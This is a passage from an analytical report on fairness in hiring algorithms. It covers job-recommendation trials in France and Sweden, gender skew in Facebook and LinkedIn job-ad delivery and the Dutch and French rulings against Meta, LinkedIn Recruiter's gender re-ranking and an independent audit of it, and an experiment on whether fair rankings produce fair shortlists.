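| Unemployed for less than the median time | 17% | +0.07 | 0.12 |
| Unemployed for longer | 14% | +0.22 | 0.11 |

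The results don't establish that the effect differs between women and men, even though the effect for women is significant after a correction for testing several groups and the effect for men is close to zero. The difference is 0.33 points, and its standard error is about 0.17 if the estimates are independent, which gives a p-value of about 0.05 before any correction. The true difference would have to be nearly 0.5 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Behaghel and colleagues also ran two machine-learning tests that search for groups with different effects, and neither found any. They call the evidence for larger effects among women limited.

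The French results by education point in the opposite direction from Sweden's, where people without a diploma gained more. Both results could be right, because the two trials used different outcomes and different kinds of recommendation. But they give a platform little basis for predicting which group its own system would help.

### More search or better targeting

The emails could have worked by making people search more or by directing the same effort to better firms. The team's explanation has changed across versions of the paper. The first version, *Directing job search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2020), followed people for two months. Women's job-finding rate rose by 0.2 percentage points from 12.9%, and the team found no significant effect for men.

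The December 2022 version, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, estimated that women's job-finding rate rose by 0.26 percentage points from 17.43%, and attributed the gain to greater search effort. It concluded that men concentrated their search on the firms on the website and those named in the emails. Men found more jobs at these firms and fewer elsewhere, so their overall job-finding rate hardly changed. Both women and men became more likely to get jobs at the firms recommended to them.

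These versions analyse the same experiment, so their agreement about women is not replication. Later evidence also gives less support to the search-effort explanation. Slides from July 2024, *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues), report no significant rise in total applications, although the share of people using the website rose from 20% to 25%. In the 2024 paper, most of the gain in short-term jobs came from firms on the website (0.11 points), with little change at other firms. But neither result is broken down by sex, and only about 3,000 people answered the survey on applications, so women may still have searched somewhat more.

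The evidence for targeting is more direct. Recommending a firm to a person raised the chance that the firm hired them by 18%, from 0.042% to 0.049%. Each person received about six recommendations, so this adds roughly 0.04 percentage points to their chance of finding a job. That is less than half of the 0.11-point gain at firms on the website. The rest could come from people finding other firms on the website, or from chance.

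Better targeting had a small effect mainly because few people followed the advice. Recipients applied to 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, and Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to 6.2% anyway. The difference is about one extra application for every 15 people, each of whom sent around 40 applications over the four months. The advice was good, since one in 143 applications to recommended firms led to a job, compared with one in 386 if people had applied across the site's firms without such targeting.

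Another French trial found even less effect on employment. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues tested Bob Emploi, a platform that offers search tips and suggests occupations and places to look, in a trial of 212,277 people. Users adopted some of the tips, but a summary from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics reports no effect on any employment outcome and describes this null result as precise.

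The more recent trials by Bied and colleagues compare ranking methods with one another, and the team emphasises gains in clicks and applications. It calls the trials beta tests and did not design them to measure the effects of large-scale use.

### When one person's job is another's rejection

A trial can overstate the benefit of recommendations if the people who receive them take jobs from the people who don't, which economists call displacement. Suppose 1,000 women see recommendations and 1,000 don't, and 100 in each group would have found work without the system. The recommendations help the first group get ten more jobs, but eight of these would have gone to women in the second group. The trial would show 110 hires against 92, a gain of 1.8 percentage points, although the 2,000 women together gained only two jobs, or 0.1 points.

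If the eight jobs would otherwise have gone to men, the comparison becomes 110 against 100. The one-point gain measured for women is then real, but men have lost eight jobs. Women and men often work in different occupations, so women may compete mainly with other women. A trial's estimate for women could therefore include losses among women in the comparison group.

The Swedish design provides some evidence on congestion. In the table of hires per 100,000 pairs, people who saw no recommendations got 45.7 jobs at eligible vacancies and 46.4 at hidden ones. They applied to both at the same rate, so the 1.5% shortfall measures the effect of tougher competition for the displayed jobs. The shortfall is not statistically significant, and Le Barbanchon and colleagues conclude that congestion was minor. But the 95% interval includes a shortfall of nearly 5%, and the comparison would not detect competition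 that affected both kinds of vacancy equally.

For that reason, from November 2021 the team withheld recommendations from a random half of local markets, defined by commuting zone and skill level. Stockholm was excluded from the randomisation. In markets with recommendations, vacancies that the system never displayed received 4.4% fewer applications than vacancies in markets without recommendations. This difference was not significant either, but the data are compatible with a loss of over 11%. It also measures the applications employers received and gives little information about which job seekers lost out.

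If recommendations help more job seekers find work without displacing others, employers should hire more people in total. Swedish firms with a larger share of eligible vacancies did not hire significantly more, but the team points out that these vacancies received only 2% more applications, which may be too few to visibly affect hiring. The first version of the French study reported a 4% rise in permanent hires at firms that the website displayed first, but the rise was only marginally significant. Women did not account for this rise, even though the gain among job seekers was concentrated among women.

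The French team tested for congestion by recommending some firms to more job seekers than others. Firms in one group appeared in emails to 85 job seekers on average, and firms in the other to 41. Applications to the first group succeeded 0.66% of the time, against 0.77% for the second (p = 0.09). It is plausible that congestion lowered the success rate, but not by this much. The extra emails raised applications by only about 4%, while the success rate fell by 13%, which would mean that firms hired fewer people because more applied. Chance probably accounts for much of the difference.

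The team's conclusion about total employment has also changed. In 2022, it estimated that the emails increased job finding overall, because moving some people out of crowded occupations helped those who stayed. By 2024, Behaghel and colleagues called their estimates of these indirect effects too imprecise to be informative. A comparison with commuting zones outside the trial was also too imprecise.

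Displacement may grow as more people receive the same advice. Behaghel and colleagues cite a Danish trial that found considerable displacement when most job seekers in a local market received information about vacancies in their own and related occupations. The Swedish team suggests that personalised lists reduce this risk by spreading applicants across more employers. The Swedish and French displacement estimates do not separate women from men, so women's gain in the French trial could have come partly at the expense of other women.

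## Job advertisements: who is shown the vacancy

Employers can also pay Facebook or LinkedIn to show a vacancy to people, many of whom aren't looking for work. An auction determines who sees it. Fabris and colleagues place job advertising in the first stage of hiring and warn that biased decisions at early stages leave later stages with a pool that misrepresents some groups.

### How an auction chooses the audience

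The advertiser writes the ad, picks a target audience, sets a budget and states an objective, such as getting clicks. Each time someone in that audience opens the site, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. According to Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, the result depends on the advertisers' bids and on a relevance score, which reflects how likely the person is to respond. The platforms keep their formulas secret, but a simple version would be

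value of showing the ad = bid per click × predicted probability of a click

Suppose a garage advertises a mechanic's job and asks for a mixed audience. It bids €2 per click, and the platform predicts that men will click 2.1% of the time and women 1.9%, so showing the ad is worth 4.2 cents for a man and 3.8 cents for a woman. If the best rival offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 5 cents, the garage wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. Men are therefore 50% more likely to see the ad, although their predicted click rate is only about 10% higher.

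Prices can skew delivery even when predicted clicks are equal. Say the platform predicts a 2% chance of a click for everyone, so the ad is always worth 4 cents. Rival offers to reach men again range from 3 to 5 cents, but shops pay more to reach women, so those offers range from 3.5 to 5.5 cents. The garage now wins 50% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found evidence of this price effect in *Algorithmic Bias?*, a field test of an ad for careers in science and technology. They targeted men and women alike, but more men saw the ad. Women who saw it were no less likely to click, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. They attribute the gap to other advertisers, who pay more to reach young women.

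Predicted response seems to matter too. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver and targeted a balanced audience, but Facebook delivered the ads to audiences skewed by gender and race. The researchers ruled out targeting and competition from other advertisers as causes, which left Facebook's delivery algorithm as the remaining explanation. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports similar results from Europe, although Facebook suspected the group's Spanish ads of being a "get rich quick scheme" and suspended them all within hours.

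The two causes need different remedies, because better click predictions would not lower high prices. An employer could bid more to reach women, but Facebook and LinkedIn restrict targeting by gender for job ads. This restriction is meant to stop employers from excluding women, but it also makes it harder to pay extra to reach them.

### Two similar jobs, one audience

A platform could defend a skewed lumberjack ad by arguing that more men are qualified for the job. Imana and colleagues designed their audit to test that defence. They bought two ads at the same time and aimed them at the same audience. The jobs had similar requirements, but the employers had different gender mixes. If the algorithm chooses who sees an ad based only on qualifications, the two ads should reach the same share of women.

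| Job | Ad for the more male workplace | Ad for the more female workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women are 17.9% of sales staff at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women are 62% at jewellers) |

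The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list gender. Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad. LinkedIn doesn't, but it reports the number of viewers in each county. The researchers therefore uploaded only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so they could infer a viewer's gender from the county. For some runs they swapped the halves. The ads used neutral text and images and linked to real vacancies. Each had a budget of $50, and each pair ran three times on each platform in February 2021.

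The test compares s₁ and s₂, the shares of women among the people who saw each ad:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s is the share of women across both ads, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the site displayed each ad (impressions). A Z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as skew at the 5% level.

On Facebook, all nine runs were skewed. The Instacart and Netflix ads reached a larger share of women than the Domino's and Nvidia ads, in line with the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs, for the sales jobs, crossed the threshold, and it did so narrowly. Nine tests of a platform with no skew would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time. The paper also contradicts itself on the direction of this result. It says the skew was the opposite of what the researchers expected, but describes more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which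 is what they expected.

LinkedIn's good result is less certain than Facebook's bad one because the LinkedIn samples were small. LinkedIn hides the location when two or fewer people in a county see an ad, which removed 31% to 44% of impressions in the runs for which the paper gives a breakdown. In one of these runs, women made up 49% of the known audience for Domino's and 55% for Instacart. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 900 impressions between the two ads, Z is about 1.6. A run of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is nine points or more, so the study could have missed moderate skew on LinkedIn.

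Facebook's Z-scores for the sales jobs were 11 or more. With a few thousand impressions per ad, that means a gap of over ten percentage points, which the LinkedIn runs would probably have detected. The Z-score formula assumes that impressions are independent, and they aren't if the same person sees an ad repeatedly. But even if everyone saw each ad twice, a Z-score of 11 would fall only to about 8.

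The paired design cannot detect a skew that affects both ads equally. If women cost more to reach than men, both ads will reach fewer women, the share of women will match across the two ads, and Z will be close to zero. The method would therefore miss the skew that Lambrecht and Tucker found. Imana and colleagues cancelled out prices on purpose, to isolate the platform's algorithm, but a woman who sees neither ad misses both vacancies whether the cause is price or the algorithm.

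The audit also doesn't rule out differences in interest. More women than men may want to sell jewellery, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues argue that this may not excuse the platform, because a preference for one employer over another isn't a qualification. Their results still seriously weaken the defence that Facebook was only matching people to jobs they could do.

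### What the advertiser asks for

In those runs, the researchers chose the objective they thought most employers would choose. On Facebook this is called "conversions", and Facebook looks for people likely to take an action such as applying. With the equivalent objective on LinkedIn, LinkedIn looks for people likely to view or click on the ad. The researchers then repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, under which Facebook tries to show the ad to as many people in the target audience as possible.

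In the simple formula above, an advertiser who wants reach would bid per view, so the formula would no longer include predicted clicks. Prices could still make both ads in a pair reach fewer women, but the share of women should then be the same for both.

With the reach objective, at least two of the three runs for each kind of job were still significantly skewed. The gaps were smaller than with conversions, and drivers and sales associates each had one run with no significant skew. So the employer's objective probably made the skew worse, but Facebook's system produced some of it even when the employer hadn't asked for clicks or applications. The evidence that the skew was smaller with reach is weaker than the evidence for the skew itself, because the researchers ran the two objectives at different times, while the ads in each pair ran together.

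The objective also affects who is responsible. If the advertiser chooses conversions, Facebook can argue that it found the likely applicants the advertiser wanted, but it can't argue this if the advertiser chooses reach. Imana and colleagues add that Facebook controls how both objectives work, and that it knew these were job ads because the researchers had declared them as such.

### Matched profiles on Chinese job boards

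In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2024) registered pairs of fictitious job seekers on four Chinese job boards. The two profiles in each pair differed only in gender, so neither qualifications nor work history could explain a systematic difference in their recommendations.

The jobs that a board recommended only to the woman offered lower wages and asked for less experience, though these differences were modest. The wording differed much more, and the jobs shown only to the woman used more stereotypically feminine language. Zhang and Kuhn concluded that the boards were mostly using declared gender directly when matching profiles to jobs, and that learning from the behaviour of users or recruiters contributed little.

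This would be easier to fix than Facebook's problem, since a job board can stop using the gender field. That might not be enough, however, because when the French team withheld gender from MUSE, the other inputs still revealed it.

Matched profiles give a cleaner comparison than ads because the researcher controls all the information the job board has about each person. They provide less evidence about how a system treats real people with years of click history. Because fictitious people can't take jobs, researchers also can't use this method to follow anyone through to a hire.

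### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook ads for real vacancies without targeting either gender. Men were 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the ad for pilots. Women were 95% of those who saw the ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the ad for psychologists. The group repeated the test in other countries, including France and the Netherlands, and took the results to regulators.

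These percentages need a baseline, because women may use Facebook more than men or be online at different times. But if the ads had the same target audience, no baseline can make them all fair, because an audience can't be both 95% women and 96% men. At least one of the ads must have missed people it should have reached. These tests show a much larger skew than the audit by Imana and colleagues, but unlike that audit, they don't control for qualifications, because the jobs they compare need different training.

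On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook, had discriminated indirectly by gender when showing job ads to Dutch users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains the Institute's reasoning that Facebook's algorithm, which learns from clicks, can pick up and reinforce stereotypes. Meta acknowledged that the algorithm could use gender data and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping.

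Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers, give more of the legal argument in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Under Dutch equal treatment law, showing job ads is a service, and whoever provides it must not discriminate. Global Witness's figures were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to disprove but didn't. The institute held that Meta must check its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

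The complaint also covered age. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview from October 2026, a lawyer for one of the complainants says that the ads had reached some age groups more than others, but the institute found no age discrimination. Meta maintained throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025*, which doesn't name the platform, describes an ad for a childcare job whose audience was 94% women and an ad for a pilot's job whose audience was 85% men. The watchdog reasoned that men lose the chance to apply for jobs mostly held by women, and women for jobs mostly held by men, and that women are harmed further if the men's jobs pay better. It recommended that the platform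 make its job ads non-discriminatory within three months. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Both bodies based their decisions on who saw the ads, and neither required evidence about applications or hires. Neither body can compel Meta to comply as a court could. In the United States, Real Women in Trucking (2022) asked the federal employment regulator to investigate gender and age discrimination in Facebook's job ads.

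After lawsuits by American civil rights groups, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by age, gender or postcode in the US, and later extended the restriction to Canada and the EU, according to Anadolu Ajansı. The restriction would not have changed Global Witness's results, because the group hadn't targeted its ads by gender. A settlement with the US Justice Department went further, requiring Facebook to build a new system to address discrimination in how it delivers housing ads.

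Correcting the delivery of job ads again raises the problem of levelling down. In the mechanic example, the platform could treat the garage's bid for women as €2.21 per click instead of €2, so that the ad wins 60% of auctions for both sexes, but someone would have to pay the extra 21 cents. The platform could instead treat the bid for men as €1.81, so that the ad wins 40% for both. Women would then see the ad no more often than before, and a third fewer men would see it.

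### Whether unequal exposure changes who gets hired

Exposure can be treated as a fairness question in itself because people can't apply for a job they don't know about, and those who never saw the vacancy don't know they have anything to complain about. A fair employer can't correct the problem either, because it chooses only among people who apply.

Skewed exposure also produces selective labels. If Facebook rarely shows mechanic jobs to women, it records few clicks from the women who would have been interested, so its predictions have little chance to improve.

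However, the effect on hires could be large or small. Suppose that 60% of the men and 40% of the women in an audience see the garage's ad, and that men and women who know about the job are equally likely to get it. If the ad is the only way to hear about the job, the impact ratio for hires is 0.67, the same as for exposure.

But many people could find the vacancy on a job board or through a friend. In the Swedish trial, showing someone a recommended vacancy raised their chance of going to work for that employer by only 11%, because many people found these jobs without the recommendation. If the garage's ad had the same effect, the impact ratio for hires would be about 0.98, a gap that an auditor would struggle to detect.

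The true figure for Facebook could lie anywhere between these, or outside them if men and women respond differently to the ad. The Swedish job seekers were already using a job board, so they could easily find vacancies that the system didn't recommend. Someone scrolling through Facebook may have no other way of hearing that the garage is hiring, which would make unequal exposure matter more. But if the auction's predictions are accurate, the people it leaves out may be mostly those who wouldn't have applied.

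None of the ad audits can settle this, because the auditors could see how many people an ad reached but not who applied or got the job. Finding out would take a randomised trial of job ads like the Swedish one.

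## LinkedIn Recruiter: balancing who appears in search results

LinkedIn Recruiter is a paid search tool that determines which people an employer sees, whereas ad auctions determine who sees a vacancy. A recruiter enters criteria such as skills, location and experience, and the tool returns a ranked list, 25 people to a page. When thousands of people match, the recruiter will never look at most of them.

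LinkedIn found years ago that its matching algorithms were referring more men than women for open roles, according to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021). The algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter, and men tended to seek new jobs more aggressively. LinkedIn kept these algorithms and added a step that reorders their results. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how this step works.

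### Setting a target and filling the places

The target is each gender's share of everyone who matches the recruiter's search. If 40% of them are women, the method aims for 40% women in the first five results, the first ten, the first 100 and so on. People come in whole numbers, so the rule allows for rounding:

⌊p × k⌋ ≤ group members in the first k places ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

Here p is the group's target share, and the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up.

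The algorithm fills one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining member gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining person from any group still below its maximum. The table uses invented scores to show ten places filled with a 40% target for women.

| Place | Women required so far | Women allowed so far | Order by score alone | Order after re-ranking |
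|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Man, 93 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Man, 91 | Woman, 90 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Woman, 90 | Man, 91 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Man, 89 | Woman, 85 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Man, 88 | Man, 89 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | Man, 86 | Man, 88 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | Woman, 85 | Woman, 80 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | Man, 84 | Man, 86 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | Man, 82 | Woman, 78 |

Women now hold four of the top ten places instead of two. Two women with scores of 80 and 78 have replaced two men with scores of 84 and 82.

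Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches the search as qualified, so they regard the method as a form of equal opportunity. Whether it is one depends on the recruiter's criteria. If a recruiter searches for a job title that few women have held, the target for women will be low even if many women with other titles could do the job.

The algorithm always works with two or three groups but can fail with four or more, which could happen if LinkedIn balanced gender and ethnicity together. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two highest-scoring candidates come from the two small groups. They take the first two places. Each large group should then have a candidate in the top three, but only one place is left. Geyik and colleagues propose another algorithm that avoids this problem, but LinkedIn deployed the simpler one, for gender only.

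### The 2018 test

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom got re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%.

This is a strict measure, because one shortfall anywhere in the list makes a search unrepresentative. With a 40% target, a list drawn at random from a large pool would meet the rule over ten places only about 8% of the time. The original 33% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of searches were badly skewed.

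A second measure, skew, shows the size of the change better. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top results to its target share, so 0 means the group is on target. For each search, Geyik and colleagues took the skew of the worse-off gender, which they call MinSkew. In the top 100 results, average MinSkew rose from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% of the target share to 99%.

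To check for business harm, LinkedIn counted the messages recruiters sent and the messages candidates answered positively. Neither changed significantly, and both stayed within about 1%. LinkedIn then gave the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

These totals show that recruiters went on using the tool much as before, but not whether women benefited. If recruiters had been sending 25 of every 100 messages to women, the total would be the same whether they now sent 35 to women or scrolled past the added women and still sent 25. The published results don't break down messages, replies, interviews or hires by gender. LinkedIn could have followed up with confirmed hires by gender, though few would have appeared within three weeks.

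Geyik and colleagues say the underlying scores were optimised for the likelihood of a successful hire. But the 2018 paper they cite for the details, by Geyik, Guo and colleagues, describes models that predict messages and positive replies. So in the test, LinkedIn balanced a ranking built on early responses and judged the result by the same kind of response.

### An outside audit

In November 2025, Behzad, Devic and colleagues posted the first independent audit of this search tool, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. Behzad and colleagues also published a shorter version in the AAAI 2026 proceedings. It reports the same data, so it isn't a replication.

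The researchers worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches from New York on Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of Recruiter that costs $170 a month, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches were plain job titles such as "civil engineer", and the researchers saved the first 200 results for each. The other 38 were detailed searches based on real job postings. The researchers wrote these with a language model and narrowed each one until Recruiter Lite could show the whole list of results. They repeated most searches over several days.

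The researchers inferred gender from first names, mainly using US government records of baby names. In a check of 5,700 profiles, these labels agreed 95% of the time with labels that two of the researchers assigned from full names and photos. Inferring race from names worked much less well, with 72% agreement even when the only categories were non-Hispanic white and everyone else.

In nearly every detailed search analysed, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 results than of the whole list. The next table gives the average shortfall in percentage points and the result of putting the same candidates in random order.

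| | Women, top 25 | Men, top 25 | Women, top 100 | Men, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Detailed searches | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Random order | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Both genders can fall short at once because Recruiter Lite hides the names of people outside the user's network, who take up places in the results without being counted as women or men. In the top 25, women's shortfall was more than three points larger than men's in both sets of searches, while the two shortfalls were about equal when the results were in random order. These averages are imprecise because each set has only about 30 usable searches and results varied widely from search to search.

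In the job-title searches, the difference had disappeared by the top 100 results. Behzad and colleagues say it had essentially disappeared by the third or fourth page in the detailed searches too, but their averages still show a difference of about three points.

They interpret the shrinking gaps as a sign that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by gender. This is weak evidence, because under any ranking method the gaps shrink as more of the list is counted, until the full list matches the pool. Six of the eight searches with the best data returned fewer than 200 people, so the top 100 was most of the pool.

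For race, neither group was consistently ahead, and the labels were too unreliable to rule out a gap.

### Who stays on the list

Recruiters often repeat a search over several days, so the audit also measured how many people dropped out of the top results. In the job-title searches, 39% of the women in the top 25 had dropped out after one day, compared with 34% of the men. After four days, the figures were 81% and 73%. A statistical model estimated the gap at about seven percentage points for the top 25 and four for the top 50, both significant, and showed no gap for the top 75 or 100.

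This may partly be the same problem measured again, because if women sit lower within the top 25, a small reshuffle is more likely to push them off the page. Some people may also have disappeared from the results because they found a job, and Behzad and colleagues couldn't tell those cases from changes in the ranking.

### Why the audit and LinkedIn disagree

Behzad and colleagues tested their results against LinkedIn's reported MinSkew of −0.011. They estimated −0.360 for the top 25 and −0.213 for the top 100, so the underrepresented gender had about 70% of its target share in the top 25 and 81% in the top 100. Both differences were highly statistically significant.

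However, a random order would fail this test too. In the researchers' random rankings, women's average skew in the top 100 was −0.072, and the average MinSkew must be at least that low because MinSkew is the lower of two skews. Rounding can also lower the skew on the first page. With a 30% target, LinkedIn's rule permits seven women in 25 places, a skew of −0.07. So the test is good evidence that these searches were less balanced than LinkedIn had reported, but it doesn't show that the ranking favoured men. The evidence for that is the gap between women and men near the top, which is less certain.

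LinkedIn's figure is also ambiguous, because Geyik and colleagues define skew with natural logarithms but use base 10 in their worked example. If they used base 10 for their results too, −0.011 would mean 97.5% of the target instead of 99%, which is still far above what the audit found.

Errors in inferring gender are unlikely to have created the gap. If women are 40% of the pool and 30% of the top results, and the researchers mislabel 5% of each gender, they would measure 41% and 32%. Random errors therefore make a gap look slightly smaller. But LinkedIn also inferred gender, and a list that is balanced by LinkedIn's labels could look unbalanced by the researchers' labels, particularly if the labels differ for people near the top.

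The searches differed as well. LinkedIn averaged over real searches by its customers, while the researchers chose their own searches, and the eight of these with the best data were all for technology jobs. LinkedIn may also balance results differently in the full Recruiter product than in Recruiter Lite.

Perhaps the most important difference is that LinkedIn had changed its standard. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) makes predictive parity the default test for Recruiter's models, which means that women and men with the same score should have the same rate of real outcomes. People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests profiles, failed this test because women formed more connections than men with the same score. The model was underrating women, so the team decided to correct it.

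Predictive parity doesn't require balanced results. In the ten-place example, ranking by score alone could satisfy it perfectly with only two women in the top ten. The 2023 framework classes representative re-ranking as "product equity", a separate set of measures that LinkedIn can add to a model that already treats people equally. LinkedIn's 2025 rankings could therefore have met its 2023 standard while failing its 2019 one. Behzad and colleagues had to rely on LinkedIn's published papers to describe the system, and they acknowledge that it may have changed. LinkedIn does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit.

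### The list and the decision

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues point out that the AI assists the recruiter, who makes the hiring decision. Some of LinkedIn's products divide the work this way. Thier (2022), in *Corporate America is still too male*, describes "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when a search returns an unbalanced mix of men and women. The nudges suggest other skills, locations or companies to include, and the recruiter chooses whether to act. Behzad and colleagues never saw a nudge in their searches.

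The defence is reasonable for candidates the employer has seen. If a recruiter ignores the women on a balanced list, the re-ranking isn't to blame for the result. HR Dive reports a study in which recruiters usually double-checked LinkedIn's ranked results.

But recruiters can't check people they never reach. Suppose women are 40% of a large pool. A balanced first page of 25 people would have ten women and 15 men, but the actual page has seven women and 18 men. A recruiter who reads only that page and messages one person in five, regardless of gender, will message 14 women over ten such searches instead of 20. Since the recruiter ignores gender, the shortfall comes entirely from the list.

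Opponents of LinkedIn's diversity features have made a version of this argument. According to Fox News, the company said its hiring products have no filters to exclude candidates by race, gender or other protected categories. The Equal Protection Project, an advocacy group, replied in a letter posted by Legal Insurrection (2023) that LinkedIn was filtering for employers by making some candidates more visible, "so the result is the same". The group thinks LinkedIn favours minority candidates, while the audit found that women ranked too low. Both objections depend on the assumption that the order of the list affects who gets hired.

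### Learning from recruiters

Separating the search results from recruiters' decisions is harder to defend when those decisions help produce the next results. Polatkan, a LinkedIn engineer, gave a talk on models that learn from "recruiter engagement and candidate response".

Suppose recruiters see 100 men and 100 equally suitable women, and message 20 of the men and 10 of the women. Half of those messaged in each group reply positively, giving 10 successes for men and 5 for women. A model trained on these successes learns to score people with profiles like the women's about half as high. Its predictions are accurate, so it satisfies predictive parity, but it has learned the recruiters' preference for men.

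Re-ranking limits the damage. Its target is based on the share of women among the candidates who match the search, so women keep their share of places however low their scores fall. But if recruiters often pass over women who have taken career breaks, those women will still rank below other women, even though the list looks balanced by gender.

The audit could not measure how a recruiter's own choices affect later searches. Behzad and colleagues avoided opening profiles because LinkedIn uses such activity to adjust what that recruiter sees next. A recruiter who had clicked mostly on men for a year might get a more skewed list than the researchers did.

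Missing data can have a similar effect. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that if a group has rarely used the site, the model may give its members scores close to zero, so that even a highly qualified person never appears. They propose setting aside a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show people who may be qualified but about whom the model knows little. If those people do well, their results go into the training data and the model starts to rank them higher without help. This can correct low scores caused by a lack of data, but if recruiters ignore qualified women in those sessions too, the model will have more evidence for ranking them low.

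## From ranked list to shortlist and job offer

LinkedIn's test of re-ranking showed that women appeared in search results about as often as its target required, but it didn't show whether recruiters picked them. Much of the research on fair ranking also measures exposure but not selection. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites the usual argument for measuring exposure, that people at the top of a list get more of a recruiter's attention whether or not anyone hires them. Equal exposure would also produce equal shortlists if attention turned into selection at the same rate for every group, but two experiments and a study at a Danish recruitment agency suggest that it often doesn't.

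### Three rankings of the same candidates

Fabris, Rus and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, published in December 2025. They recruited 142 people living in Europe through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and asked each to draw up shortlists for ten jobs, from warehouse specialist to paediatric nurse. Each list had 10 or 20 invented candidates, from which the participant chose one or three. Half the candidates had European names, and half had names from countries such as Morocco, Nigeria and Pakistan. Both groups had the same mix of experience, education and skills.

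Other paid raters, who couldn't see names, employers or schools, scored each candidate's fitness for the job from 1 to 5. The researchers then built three rankings. The fitness ranking put the highest scores first. For the discriminatory ranking, they sorted Europeans and non-Europeans into separate lists by score, then filled each place from the European list with a probability of 0.8. For the positive-action ranking, they used the same method with a probability of 0.2. Every participant saw all three rankings, on different jobs.

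To measure exposure, they assumed that attention falls by a constant proportion from one place to the next. Suppose each place gets 80% of the attention of the place above it. Five Europeans who fill the top half of a list of ten then get 75% of the exposure, and if they fill the bottom half they get 25%. The main measure of outcomes was

relative disparity = (shortlisting rate of Europeans − rate of non-Europeans) / the higher of the two rates

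When Europeans do better, the disparity equals one minus the impact ratio, so a disparity of 0.12 means an impact ratio of 0.88. The last column of the table covers the half of the conditions in which a candidate's rank mattered most.

| Ranking | Who gets more exposure | Disparity, all conditions | Disparity, high position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | Europeans | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Fitness | Neither | 0.12 | 0.19 |
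| Positive action | Non-Europeans | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Under the fitness ranking, Europeans and non-Europeans had almost equal exposure, but non-Europeans were about 12% less likely to make the shortlist (p = 0.004). The shortlists became equal only when non-Europeans had much more exposure than Europeans. An auditor would therefore approve the fitness ranking and object to positive action if they measured exposure, but reach the opposite conclusions if they measured shortlisting.

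The study reports more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes, apparently counting every candidate on every list. The participants saw at most 1,420 lists in total, so the evidence is weaker than the count of outcomes makes it seem.

### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to choose people because they appear near the top of a list. If position had no effect and all the candidates were equally good, half of those chosen would come from the bottom half of the list. For jobs such as driver, where the researchers had designed all the candidates to be equally suitable, 31% of those chosen came from the bottom half. For jobs such as project manager, where candidates varied more, 18% did. Position bias explains only part of the gap between 18% and 50%, because each ranking sorted the members of a group by fitness, so participants looking for the best candidates would often find them near the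 top.

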